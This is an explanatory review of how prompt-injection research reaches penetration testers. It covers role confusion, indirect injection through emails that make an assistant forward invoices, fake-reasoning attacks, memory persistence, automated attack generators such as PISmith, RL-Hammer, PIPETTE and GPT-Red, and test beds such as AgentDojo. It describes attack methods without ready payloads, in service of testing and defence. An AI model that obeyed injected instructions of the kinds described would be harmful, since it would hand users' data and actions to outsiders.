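# From Prompt-Injection Research to Penetration Testing: Uptake, Methods and Reporting

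## What prompt injection is and what a penetration test delivers

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. The attacker places instructions in text the model reads, to make the application do something its developer did not intend. Academic researchers have studied the attack since 2022. Security firms now also check for it during penetration tests, which are authorised, time-limited attacks on a client's system that end in a report of weaknesses and fixes.

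### Why a model cannot tell instructions from data

The developer of an assistant that summarises email writes a standing set of instructions for it, called the system prompt. When the user asks what came in this morning, the application fetches the messages and combines the system prompt, the user's question and the text of the emails into one long string of tokens (the word fragments in which the model reads and writes). The model then produces its output one token at a time. If the assistant has tools, such as a function that sends mail, it uses them in the same way, by writing a request that the surrounding software carries out.

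The application labels each part of the string with its source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much those labels affect the way models represent the source of text. They trained a classifier, or probe, on models' internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different labels so that the probe could learn only the effect of the label. Then they labelled an entire short conversation about gardening as the user's. The probe still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning, and 2% of being the user's text. In several models, it gave text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output (as a fetched email would be) only a 9 to 20% probability of being tool output.

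Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with this confusion, from 2% where the probe measured the least to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues measured the confusion before the model wrote any tokens, so the measurement cannot be a by-product of the model's compliance. A probe needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders have only for models with open weights.

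Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a website builds a database command by joining its own text to a visitor's input, and the visitor types a command. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs that text as code. Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for an equivalent for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that he thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. Because a model only predicts the next token, he recommends limiting what the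 application can do once someone has fooled it. A tester who finds prompt injection therefore often has no patch to recommend and can only suggest reducing the application's permissions.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a user tells the email assistant to stop summarising and print the developer's instructions, and it does. This reveals the developer's confidential instructions but doesn't put anyone else's mail at risk.

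In indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in content the assistant will read, without interacting with the assistant directly. For example, a stranger sends the user an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. When the user makes a routine request for an inbox summary, the assistant reads the email and sends the invoice, and the user may never find out.

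A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model break its content rules. For example, a user might coax the email assistant into writing instructions for making a drug. This may embarrass the company that runs the assistant, but it need not harm any other user or system.

Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his criterion, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. Not everyone follows this distinction. Pillar Security, in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, notes that two standard industry catalogues, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. Pillar sells security products, but the confusion it describes harms buyers of tests. A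 client who orders a prompt injection test and receives a list of forbidden outputs has learned very little about whether a stranger's email can make the application move data.

### From a private report to attacks on real products

The first known report of prompt injection was private. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company, an AI safety start-up, told OpenAI of the weakness on 3 May 2022, got an acknowledgement within half an hour, and disclosed it publicly on 22 September. The next day, Jon Cefalu of Preamble gave the same date for the report in a comment under Schneier (2022), *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems*. That December, Selvi (2022) of the testing firm NCC Group credited Cefalu with the first report in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* and placed it in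 May.

Others had found the flaw by the time Preamble published. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. A day later Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. Within the week, strangers were using prompt injection to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot post absurd messages. Willison was amused at first, but in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

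All of this concerned text that users typed in themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) moved the attack into the content an application fetches, and called it indirect prompt injection. The researchers tried it on two live products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. For Bing Chat, they planted their text in local web pages that the chatbot read through a browser sidebar, so the public could not come across it. Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed in a jailbreak, yet it accepted the same kind of prompt from a page. They also built a mock assistant with prepared emails and no connection to real systems, and showed that one email containing injected instructions could make it send those instructions to the user's contacts.

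Greshake and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft, but conceded that it was a grey area whether this counted as a new vulnerability. They did not measure success rates. They wrote that their prompts often worked at the first attempt, but that on Copilot they were considerably less effective when the planted text was inside a larger program. The paper established that indirect injection could happen in products people were using, but not how often it would happen in any one of them, which is much of what a client pays a tester to find out.

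### An engagement from scope to retest

An engagement is a single paid penetration test. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets out how firms must run engagements for UK government bodies and critical infrastructure. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which experienced testers wrote for their own trade, covers commercial engagements.

A penetration test begins with scoping, in which the NCSC requires the testing firm and the customer to agree on the system, the threats to it, its component technologies and the types of test. For the email assistant, they would have to decide whether the test covers only the chat window or also the mailbox and the tool that sends mail. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* warns that a customer cannot give permission on behalf of the firms that host its services, and the UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (updated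 in 2024) also requires explicit consent from suppliers. MHCLG's *How to do penetration tests*, a ministry's instructions to its own teams, adds that the big cloud hosts mostly do not require advance permission. But an LLM application often sends its prompts to a model run by another company, which may forbid hostile prompts even if the cloud host permits testing.

The parties also agree on rules of engagement, which govern how the testers attack. PTES separates these rules from the scope, which sets what the testers attack. NIST (2008), the US standards institute, defines the rules as detailed guidelines and constraints established before the test starts. They can specify, for example, the hours of testing and what the testers should do once they are inside a system.

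The firm also fixes the number of days. Claranet (2024), a testing company, works out the days and the price from a scoping document in which the client lists items such as network addresses, web addresses and applications. PTES advises testers to estimate from past jobs, add 20% for interruptions and set a firm end date. It also warns against pricing by the address, because a business-critical application with only one address can still take a lot of work. An email assistant is one such application. Because the end date is fixed, a tester whose attack fails can't spend another month on it, as a researcher could.

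Before the test, the client hands over accounts, credentials and a technical contact. During it, the NCSC expects the firm to try each agreed threat against each major component, stay in touch with the client, and do no deliberate damage. Afterwards, the testers remove what they left behind. In an LLM application, deleting any emails they planted may not be enough, because Greshake and colleagues showed in their mock assistant that an injection could write itself into long-term memory and take effect again in a later session.

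The report gives senior managers a plain-language summary and the technical team enough detail to decide what to fix first. It must state the dates of testing, what was in and out of scope, and any restriction the customer imposed. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) similarly calls for reports on tests of financial firms to include the scope, objectives, timeline and limitations.

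The client then makes its fixes, and the testers may return for a retest to check that the weaknesses are gone. PTES recommends a clause that limits retests to a set period after the final report, because the firm is not paid until the work is complete, and the work includes the retest.

### What a finding contains

The core of the report is a list of findings, each describing one weakness, with evidence, a severity rating and a recommended fix. The table shows the main requirements of the CHECK standard alongside an invented finding for the email assistant.

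| Requirement of the NCSC | Invented finding for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the weakness exists, wherever possible | A test email, and a log in which the assistant calls its mail-sending tool after reading it |
| Describe the impact on this customer | Any outsider who can email a member of staff can obtain that person's invoices |
| Rate the risk high, medium, low or informational | High |
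| Identify the affected hosts | The assistant's server; more usefully, the model version, system prompt and tools in use |
| Give a solution, and an alternative if the full one will take too long | Remove the sending tool; until then, ask the user to approve every message |

The first row is the proof of concept, the steps and evidence that let someone else confirm that a weakness can be exploited. The fourth row fits prompt injection badly because the standard calls for hosts and network ports, which would do little to help a developer reproduce the attack.

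Testers may add a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities. The NCSC does not accept this score in place of its own rating. The firm has to combine the score with the damage this customer would suffer and the protections already in place.

A CVE is a public identifier that scanners and patching teams use to look up a specific vulnerability, usually in a product that many organisations use. A flaw in one client's home-made assistant would not normally get one, since nobody else has that assistant to patch. A vendor's disclosure policy sets out which vulnerability reports it accepts from outsiders and how to submit them. Under a bug bounty, the vendor also pays for each accepted report, whereas a penetration tester is paid for days worked, regardless of what they find.

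### General claims and local ones

Researchers and testers both write up attacks that worked, but they claim different things. Ye and colleagues claim that prompt injection follows from the way language models in general represent who is speaking. A test report on the email assistant would claim that this assistant, with its current model and tools, sent mail on a stranger's orders during two weeks in March. Either claim can be true without the other. The general weakness does little damage in an assistant that cannot send anything, and a report that found no successful attacks is poor evidence about a model the client switches to later.

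Papers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed, for a stated set of attacks, target and success check (the rule that decides whether an attempt worked). Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets, ran 100 attacks, and counted a success whenever the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Ordinary injections had an ASR of 0 to 2% on every model but one, where it was 26%. With the same task and success check, an attack the researchers designed had an ASR of 56 to 70%. A client told that a model "has an ASR of 2%" should therefore ask which attack produced the number.

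### When the same input gives a different output

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so one different token early on can change the whole answer. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors more probable tokens. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one.

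Suppose that what the assistant does after reading the stranger's email depends on a single token, which has a 70% chance of beginning a normal summary and a 30% chance of beginning a request to send mail. At a temperature of 1, the attack works in about three runs out of ten. At 0.5, the chance falls to about 16%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the attack never works.

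Greshake and colleagues ran their mock applications at temperature 0 so that others could reproduce the results. They could not set the temperature on Bing Chat, and the content around the chatbot kept changing, so they could not guarantee exact reproduction there. Testers usually work under conditions like those on Bing Chat. Even a tester who can set the temperature to 0 should hesitate to do so, because in the example above it would hide a flaw that real users encounter.

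Penetration testers are used to exploits that work every time against an unchanged target, though some conventional exploits, such as those that depend on timing, are unreliable too. If an attack works in only three runs out of ten, a tester can still establish that by repeating the attempt and counting, although this takes up some of those fixed days. SC Media, a trade publication, therefore goes too far in calling reproducible exploit development against AI models "impossible" with standard methods.

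A single demonstration is no longer enough. The developer who receives the finding may replay the email once, see an ordinary summary and close the ticket. A retest with only one attempt can also mislead, because the attack fails seven times in ten even when the assistant has not been repaired.

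## Laboratory experiments and what a tester can take from them

Researchers produce most of the published success rates for prompt injection. Before relying on these rates, a tester has to know how much the experimental conditions differ from those of an engagement.

### A paper's conditions and a tester's

The table sets a typical attack paper beside an engagement. Individual papers depart from it, and so do individual clients.

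| Condition | Typical attack paper | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Often complete, because the researchers run an open-weight model themselves | Usually only through the application, though the client may share the system prompt and logs |
| Number of attempts | Hundreds per task | Whatever the days, the request limits and the rules of engagement allow |
| Target | A bare model, or a model inside a simulated application | The client's whole application, with its filters, permissions and suppliers |
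| Success | A rule fixed in advance, which a program applies | Harm that this client recognises, with evidence a developer can replay |
| Cost | Computing time | Testers' days, and the client's bill for model use |

The number of attempts is the hardest laboratory condition for a tester to reproduce. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two attack programs that rewrite an injection after each failure, each with about 250 attempts per task. Running both on all 420 tasks in their test set could have taken 209,160 runs of the agent for each defence, so they cut the set to 40 tasks. A tester who ran both programs on the same 40 tasks against the email assistant, sending one message at a time at 30 seconds per message, would need up to 166 hours, or about a week around the clock, and the mail provider might well block the sender before then.

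Papers also differ on what counts as success. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports two success rates for attack tools of its kind. ASR@1 allows one attempt, while ASR@10 counts a success if any of ten attempts works. An attack that works three times in ten scores 30% on ASR@1 and about 97% on ASR@10, if the attempts are independent. A tester who quotes a published rate to a client needs to say which measure it uses. Even then, rates from different papers are rarely comparable because, as *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes, the field lacks a common platform for comparing defences.

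In 2023, Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues published a general criticism of this kind of research, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. A gradient measures how each small change to the input would shift the model's output, and calculating one requires access to the model's internals. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues described a gap between researchers and practitioners, and could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that the owners of network intrusion detectors do not design them for outsiders to query.

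Taken literally, the criticism hardly applies to recent work on agents. An agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, and gradients do not pass through a tool call, so He and colleagues tested only attacks that work without gradients. But their attackers could still watch every tool call and retry hundreds of times, which few strangers sending an email could do.

One good reply, from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), is that the gradient attack stands in for someone who makes random changes and keeps whatever works best. A more basic reply is that a defence has to survive attacks nobody has written yet, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued for image classifiers. A defence that stops one particular attack is very easy to build, so a fixed list of attacks mostly tests whether the developer has seen the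 list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 defences that had looked strong against fixed lists. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Worst-case attacks are the right way to test a defence, but they give a poor estimate of what will happen to one company's email assistant next month. A client may want to know both how well the defence holds up and what is likely to happen in practice. A tester who has only replayed known attacks against a new filter should list this among the report's limitations, because a clean result is then weak evidence that the filter works.

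### HouYi and the 36 commercial applications

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), one of the older studies, is the closest to a penetration test. The researchers attacked commercial products without seeing their system prompts or knowing which models the products used.

Liu and colleagues first tried the attacks then in circulation on ten products, running each attack five times, with little success. Two chatbots answered the researchers' test questions, but chatbots normally answer questions anyway. A tool that generates web pages produced one containing the requested phrase, which the researchers considered weak evidence. The attacks failed on the other seven products. Some treated the input as material to analyse. Others displayed only output in a set format, or timed out before the manipulated answer was ready.

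The researchers then built HouYi, which works more like a tester. It collects a product's documentation, asks the product ordinary questions, and uses a language model to infer from the answers what the product does. It then writes an injection to suit that function, assesses the response, and revises the injection if it failed. The researchers checked every result by hand.

HouYi succeeded at least once on 31 of 36 products, and ten vendors, including Notion, confirmed the findings. The resulting 86.1%, which now appears in marketing, uses a generous definition of vulnerable, since one success in any of five scenarios was enough. The scenarios were revealing the system prompt, writing unrelated code, adding text to an answer, drafting spam, and asking users for personal details. On most of the 31 products, HouYi succeeded five times out of five in every scenario that applied, but on one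 it succeeded only two or three times out of five.

Liu and colleagues tested only direct injection and excluded attacks through outside content, so none of the 31 results shows a stranger obtaining another user's data. The losses they describe fall on the developer, whose system prompt a competitor could copy or whose model a user could exploit for free. They estimate the loss for a product called Parea at $259.20 a day, assuming someone uses 90,000 tokens a minute around the clock. The 31 also include the two chatbots whose answers the researchers had discounted at the start. These were counted partly because they would write a sorting program on request, which the owner of a general chatbot would be unlikely to accept as a finding.

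The procedure has remained more useful than the percentage. During an engagement, a tester can learn what the application is for, adapt the attack to it, repeat each attempt and check the results by hand. A model asked for its system prompt may invent one, so Liu and colleagues had to ask vendors whether the leaks were genuine. A tester can check more directly by comparing the output with the real prompt, if the client provides it. The researchers also warned that their findings might stop reproducing as the products and their underlying models changed, which is a reason to record the date and model version of every successful attempt.

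### What AgentDojo measures

A simulated application doesn't change unless the researcher changes it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four: a Slack workspace, a bank, a travel agency, and an office suite with email, calendar and files. It includes 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. Later versions contain more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

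In each case, the agent receives a user's request, such as a question about the day's appointments. The test bed has placed an injection in the data the agent has to read, perhaps in the body of an email. The agent calls its tools, and the calls change the simulated mailbox or bank account. When the agent has finished, a short program checks whether a message has gone to the attacker's address or the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

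AgentDojo produces three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

An attack success rate can be misleading on its own, because an assistant that does nothing cannot be hijacked. He et al. tested a detector called PromptGuard on AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Against one type of attack, it held the success rate to 0.24%, but the agent completed only 16% of the users' tasks, compared with 64% without an attack. When the detector detects an injection, it discards the whole email or web page, including the information the user needed. On a client's system, that would let any stranger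 stop the assistant from working by sending it a suspicious message. A retest should therefore include ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

The strict check can also hide results a tester would report. One attack required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It never succeeded in the 2024 tests, but the agent often did one of the two, and either would be a serious finding.

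In those tests, more capable models were also often easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. A tester can check for this with little effort by running the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, as AgentDojo does. If the email assistant can't forward an invoice when its owner asks, a failed injection with the same goal isn't evidence that it resists injection.

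The test bed does not test delivery. It places the injection where the agent will read it, while a tester has to show that an outsider could get it there, past a spam filter or a permission setting. The test bed does show how much an attacker's knowledge can matter. An attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed no model by name, but in only 23.7% when it named the wrong model. A tester can avoid that mistake if the client has said which model the assistant uses, and the report should mention that the client provided this information.

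### More working attacks, no sturdier agent

In November 2026, He and colleagues examined whether a longer list of successful attacks means a more thorough test, using two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The model writes a batch, the tool tries each one on the target, and training makes successful kinds of text more likely.

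The researchers ran both tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo. PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 385 tasks (68.75%) and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it on 187 tasks (33.39%) and collected 4,282. Each tool averaged about 20 working attacks per hijacked task.

The researchers then retrained separate copies of the model on each collection, teaching it to ignore the injections and finish the user's task. They tested the retrained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using one fixed and two adaptive attacks that neither agent had been trained on, and took the highest of the three success rates for each agent. By that measure, attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection and on 11 against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz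 (2026) converts the percentages to these task counts.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second retraining method, in which the agent copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful attack hijacked each agent.

| Model and retraining method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
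|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 8 | 6 |

The results on these forty tasks cast doubt on the idea that more successes make better training material. PISmith broke twice as many tasks on Qwen3-4B, but neither row for that model shows a clear benefit. Forty tasks are too few, however, to show that the larger collection did harm. The gap between 19 and 11 is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 21 points if the tasks are independent. The other three gaps are only one or two tasks, and one of them is in the opposite direction.

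The tasks are also not fully independent. All ten Slack tasks share a single attacker's goal, as do seven of the ten travel agency tasks. He and colleagues also picked the 40 from tasks on which fixed attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B. They describe the result as a stress test of known weak spots, so 47.5% is not an estimate of the chance of hijacking such an agent in general.

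They attribute the disappointing result to the tools reusing the same few tricks. Once a tool finds a pretence that works, it earns its reward by repeating it across tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool had satisfied them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each working attack redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a dictionary of up to 32 basic strategies, and another model graded from 0 to 1 how fully the dictionary explained attacks from a different source. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its grade should have kept rising. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds.

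PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, builds this grade into the reward. A successful attack earns a bonus of 1 − E, where E is the share of the attack that known strategies explain, and a failed attack earns no bonus. PIPETTE's grade reached about 0.6. It also collected the most attacks of the three tools, 8,299, and agents retrained on them did best. With Qwen3-4B, the worst attack hijacked 8 tasks after reinforcement learning and 1 after copying. A large collection therefore does no harm in itself, but its size is a poor measure of its variety.

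The evidence that poor variety is the cause is still incomplete. Nobody has compared the grading model's judgements with human judgements, and the collections differ in size and in how the tools sampled them. He and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not claim that poor variety is the only cause.

### Counting findings

Zorz suggests that when a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, it is fair to ask how many were really the same attack. The same question applies to a penetration test. Suppose an automated tool produces 300 emails, each of which makes the assistant forward an invoice. A report that lists these as 300 findings overstates the number of weaknesses. All 300 emails exploit the same one, which is that an outsider's email can trigger the sending tool, and removing that tool would close every case.

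The 300 emails still help show how reliably the attack works, provided the tester also reports how many failed. Their variety matters more if the client instead chooses a filter or a retrained model, which may recognise one pretence and miss another. The tester should therefore keep a few examples of each strategy for the retest. Three hundred rewordings of one strategy could all fail after such a fix while the assistant remained vulnerable to another strategy.

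Attacks can be sorted by strategy, but findings are better grouped by the fix they need. Two different pretences that arrive by email and reach the same tool belong in one finding, because one change to the application stops both. If one pretence works through both an email and a shared calendar, the client may need two changes, and two findings would serve the developers better.

### Single prompts and conversations

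An attacker with access to a chat window can respond to a refusal. In a 2026 study of 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, Cisco compared attacks made over a conversation with attacks made in a single prompt. SC Media reports that the study used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 prompts. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The models also ranked differently on the two tests.

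Some of the difference may come from having more tries. The conversations averaged 4.8 prompts. The last column below shows the expected success rate if each prompt were an independent attempt, as likely to succeed as a single prompt, and one success were enough.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Expected from 4.8 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |
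| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

Repetition alone would produce roughly the rate Cisco found for Grok and Claude. GPT-5.4's rate was twice what repetition predicts, which suggests that the conversations themselves weakened its resistance. Nova Micro resisted conversations far better than single prompts, so the two sets of attacks can't have been equally strong. The calculation is crude because it treats every conversation as average in length, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole increase to persuasion.

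Cisco tested base models, meaning models without a client's application around them, so its results do not account for a client's tool permissions or filters. Some of the successes were jailbreaks, since the content categories include hate speech. Cisco concludes that protection has to sit outside the model, in guardrails and monitoring, which suits its business because it sells security products. The conclusion could still be right, and David C of the NCSC, who has no products to sell, also looks outside the model, though his remedy is to limit what the application can do.

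The study gives testers good reason to hold conversations when the scope includes a chat window, and to state how many turns each attempt took. It is less relevant to attacks emailed by a stranger, who usually sees no reply. With reasoning switched on, Grok's rate in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%, so a client may learn very little from a test of the same model in a different configuration.

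### GPT-Red, a strong tool that stays at OpenAI

The strongest automated attackers may be unavailable to outside testers. OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections, using as much computing power as some of its largest training jobs of this type. GPT-Red is rewarded when it makes another model fail, while the defending models are rewarded for resisting and completing their original tasks, and both sides improve together.

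Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* reports OpenAI's own figures. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of an existing indirect injection test. Human red-teamers succeeded in only "a small share" of them, but the comparison is less informative without an exact figure. One early discovery, a fake version of a model's reasoning, fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. That fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models mistake text in the style of their own reasoning for their actual reasoning.

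OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working application, an AI-run vending machine in its office that Andon Labs had built. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the live machine: it cut an item's price to 50 cents, listed an expensive new item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. Each would make a clear finding, because the owner can see what went wrong and what it would cost. A penetration tester could also practise on a copy first if the client has a test version, which would keep most of the failed attempts away from real users.

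OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained this way, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That is a large improvement, but it was measured against the same attacker used in training. For this reason, He et al. tested their retrained agents with unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red internal so that its capabilities do not reach real attackers, but this means an independent tester cannot run it on a client's assistant or use it to check OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's customers benefit from it through the models they use, but a company whose assistant runs on another developer's model does not. The code for RL-Hammer and PISmith is available, and He and colleagues ran both as released. To use either in the same way, a tester would need suitable hardware, a target that allows thousands of attempts, and enough time left in the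 engagement to work out which successful attacks are the same.

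## Interviews and industry documents on how research reaches testers

Three groups of academics have interviewed people who attack AI systems for an employer or for fun. Their studies describe how those people learn and what hinders them, but include few who sell penetration tests. Most public evidence about those sellers comes from what testing companies publish about themselves and from the OWASP Top 10, a ranking of risks that the companies often cite.

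### Hobbyists in the winter of 2022

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the people who posted most on Slack, Discord and Twitter about attacking language models, and asked each for more names. The interviewees' jobs included research scientist, game designer, artist, penetration tester and "inventory at a weed farm".

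The researchers started without a hypothesis and used grounded theory, a method of labeling interview passages, grouping the labels and building an explanation from the groups. The recordings totaled 1,603 minutes, about 57 per person. The researchers stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer changed the groups much. After the first interview, they began asking people to attack a model on screen, because a concrete example made the conversation more productive.

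The researchers concluded that LLM red teaming was a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits, and that people did it mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and partly out of concern about harm. They sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

Academic papers played a small part in spreading those attacks. Most jailbreaks appeared as screenshots on Twitter and Reddit, and a few prolific users kept collections that everyone else consulted. That winter, at least, the companies that built the models also learned from these hobbyists' collections, because they urgently needed people who could find the gaps.

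Inie and colleagues found a community that shares its attacks partly because they looked for people who had shared attacks in public. A consultant who breaks a client's chatbot normally can't post the screenshot. At least one interviewee was a penetration tester, but the researchers listed job titles separately from participants to protect their identities, so readers can't tell which answers came from that person. One interviewee also helped the researchers analyse the transcripts, which makes the analysis slightly less independent of the group it describes.

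The study is now mostly useful as history. Researchers have since automated much of what its interviewees did by hand, for example in RL-Hammer and PISmith, and many companies employ people to do the rest.

### Red teams inside organisations

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China, including red teamers, content moderators and product managers. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and then through the interviewees' contacts. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

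The obstacles these people described were more organisational than technical. Ren and colleagues group them as resistance, inertia and "mediocracy". Teams did little research into who their users were, and some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after a product had launched. The researchers recommend testing throughout development, guided by user research. If they are right, giving a red team more papers would not help much while its employer tests late and knows little about its users.

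Ren and colleagues also repeat an earlier complaint that AI red teaming lacks clear guidelines and reporting standards. Penetration testers have such standards, including the NCSC's CHECK scheme, although these were not written with language models in mind. A consultant who adds prompt injection to an ordinary engagement therefore starts with a report format and a retest procedure that an in-house red team may have to invent.

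The study covers prompt injection itself in less depth because its subject is harm to users from AI-generated content. The researchers turned away two people who tested AI systems in textile manufacturing because their work concerned faulty cloth. Testing whether a stranger's email can make an assistant send invoices is a different job from testing whether a chatbot gives a teenager bad advice, even if both are called red teaming.

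Red-teaming datasets are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. They are one of the more direct ways for research to reach testers, who can download them. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build, reuse or evaluate such datasets. Some wrote their prompts from scratch, some adapted existing collections, and others drew on people's real conversations with models. They treated red teaming as exploration or as classification, depending on their discipline.

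The researchers mainly criticize practitioners for overlooking context: where someone uses the model, who that person is, and what happens over several turns of conversation. A dataset must omit much of this context to work on many models. A penetration-testing engagement provides it because the work involves one client, one application and known users.

A tester who uses an existing dataset also adopts its definition of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four widely used datasets, HH-RLHF, AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench. All four define harm by what the model produces, such as text that breaks its safety rules or falls into a category like violence or self-harm. This definition suits a test for jailbreaks, but not a test of whether an outsider can access the email assistant's mailbox.

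### The missing consultants

None of these researchers set out to study consultants who sell penetration tests. The table shows how close each study came.

| Study | Interviews | Who took part | Overlap with paid penetration testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | 28 | People who publicly shared attacks on language models, and their contacts | At least one penetration tester, whose answers readers cannot identify |
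| Ren and colleagues | 17 | People in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do | Two people at independent red-teaming companies |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 | People who build, reuse or evaluate red-teaming datasets | The study concerns datasets, not client engagements |

The two people at independent companies in Ren and colleagues' sample are probably the closest to a consultant selling engagements. The sample also included outsourced red teamers, and two participants said that what they tested depended on the client's needs or on internal assignments, such as testing whether a client's social media bot would spread misinformation. These details suggest that paid work differs from the rest.

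Consultants could say whether a paper ever changed a test. They could also describe how they choose what to read, how many unpaid days it takes to turn a published attack into something they can run, and what they drop when the client has paid for only five days. Interviews with in-house teams cannot provide this information because those teams have no fixed end date and do not bill clients.

### From a paper to a slide

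Companies' own presentations partly show how research reaches testers. They are also advertising to clients, so they may make a firm's reading habits look better than they are.

In *Hacking LLM Applications*, a slide deck from the testing company Claranet, Atkinson says that academics publish new attacks daily. His closing advice on how to test includes reading papers, and he says that reading the latest research "turns tomorrow's zero-day into today's regression test". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix. A regression test is a check that developers rerun after every change to make sure an old fault has not come back.

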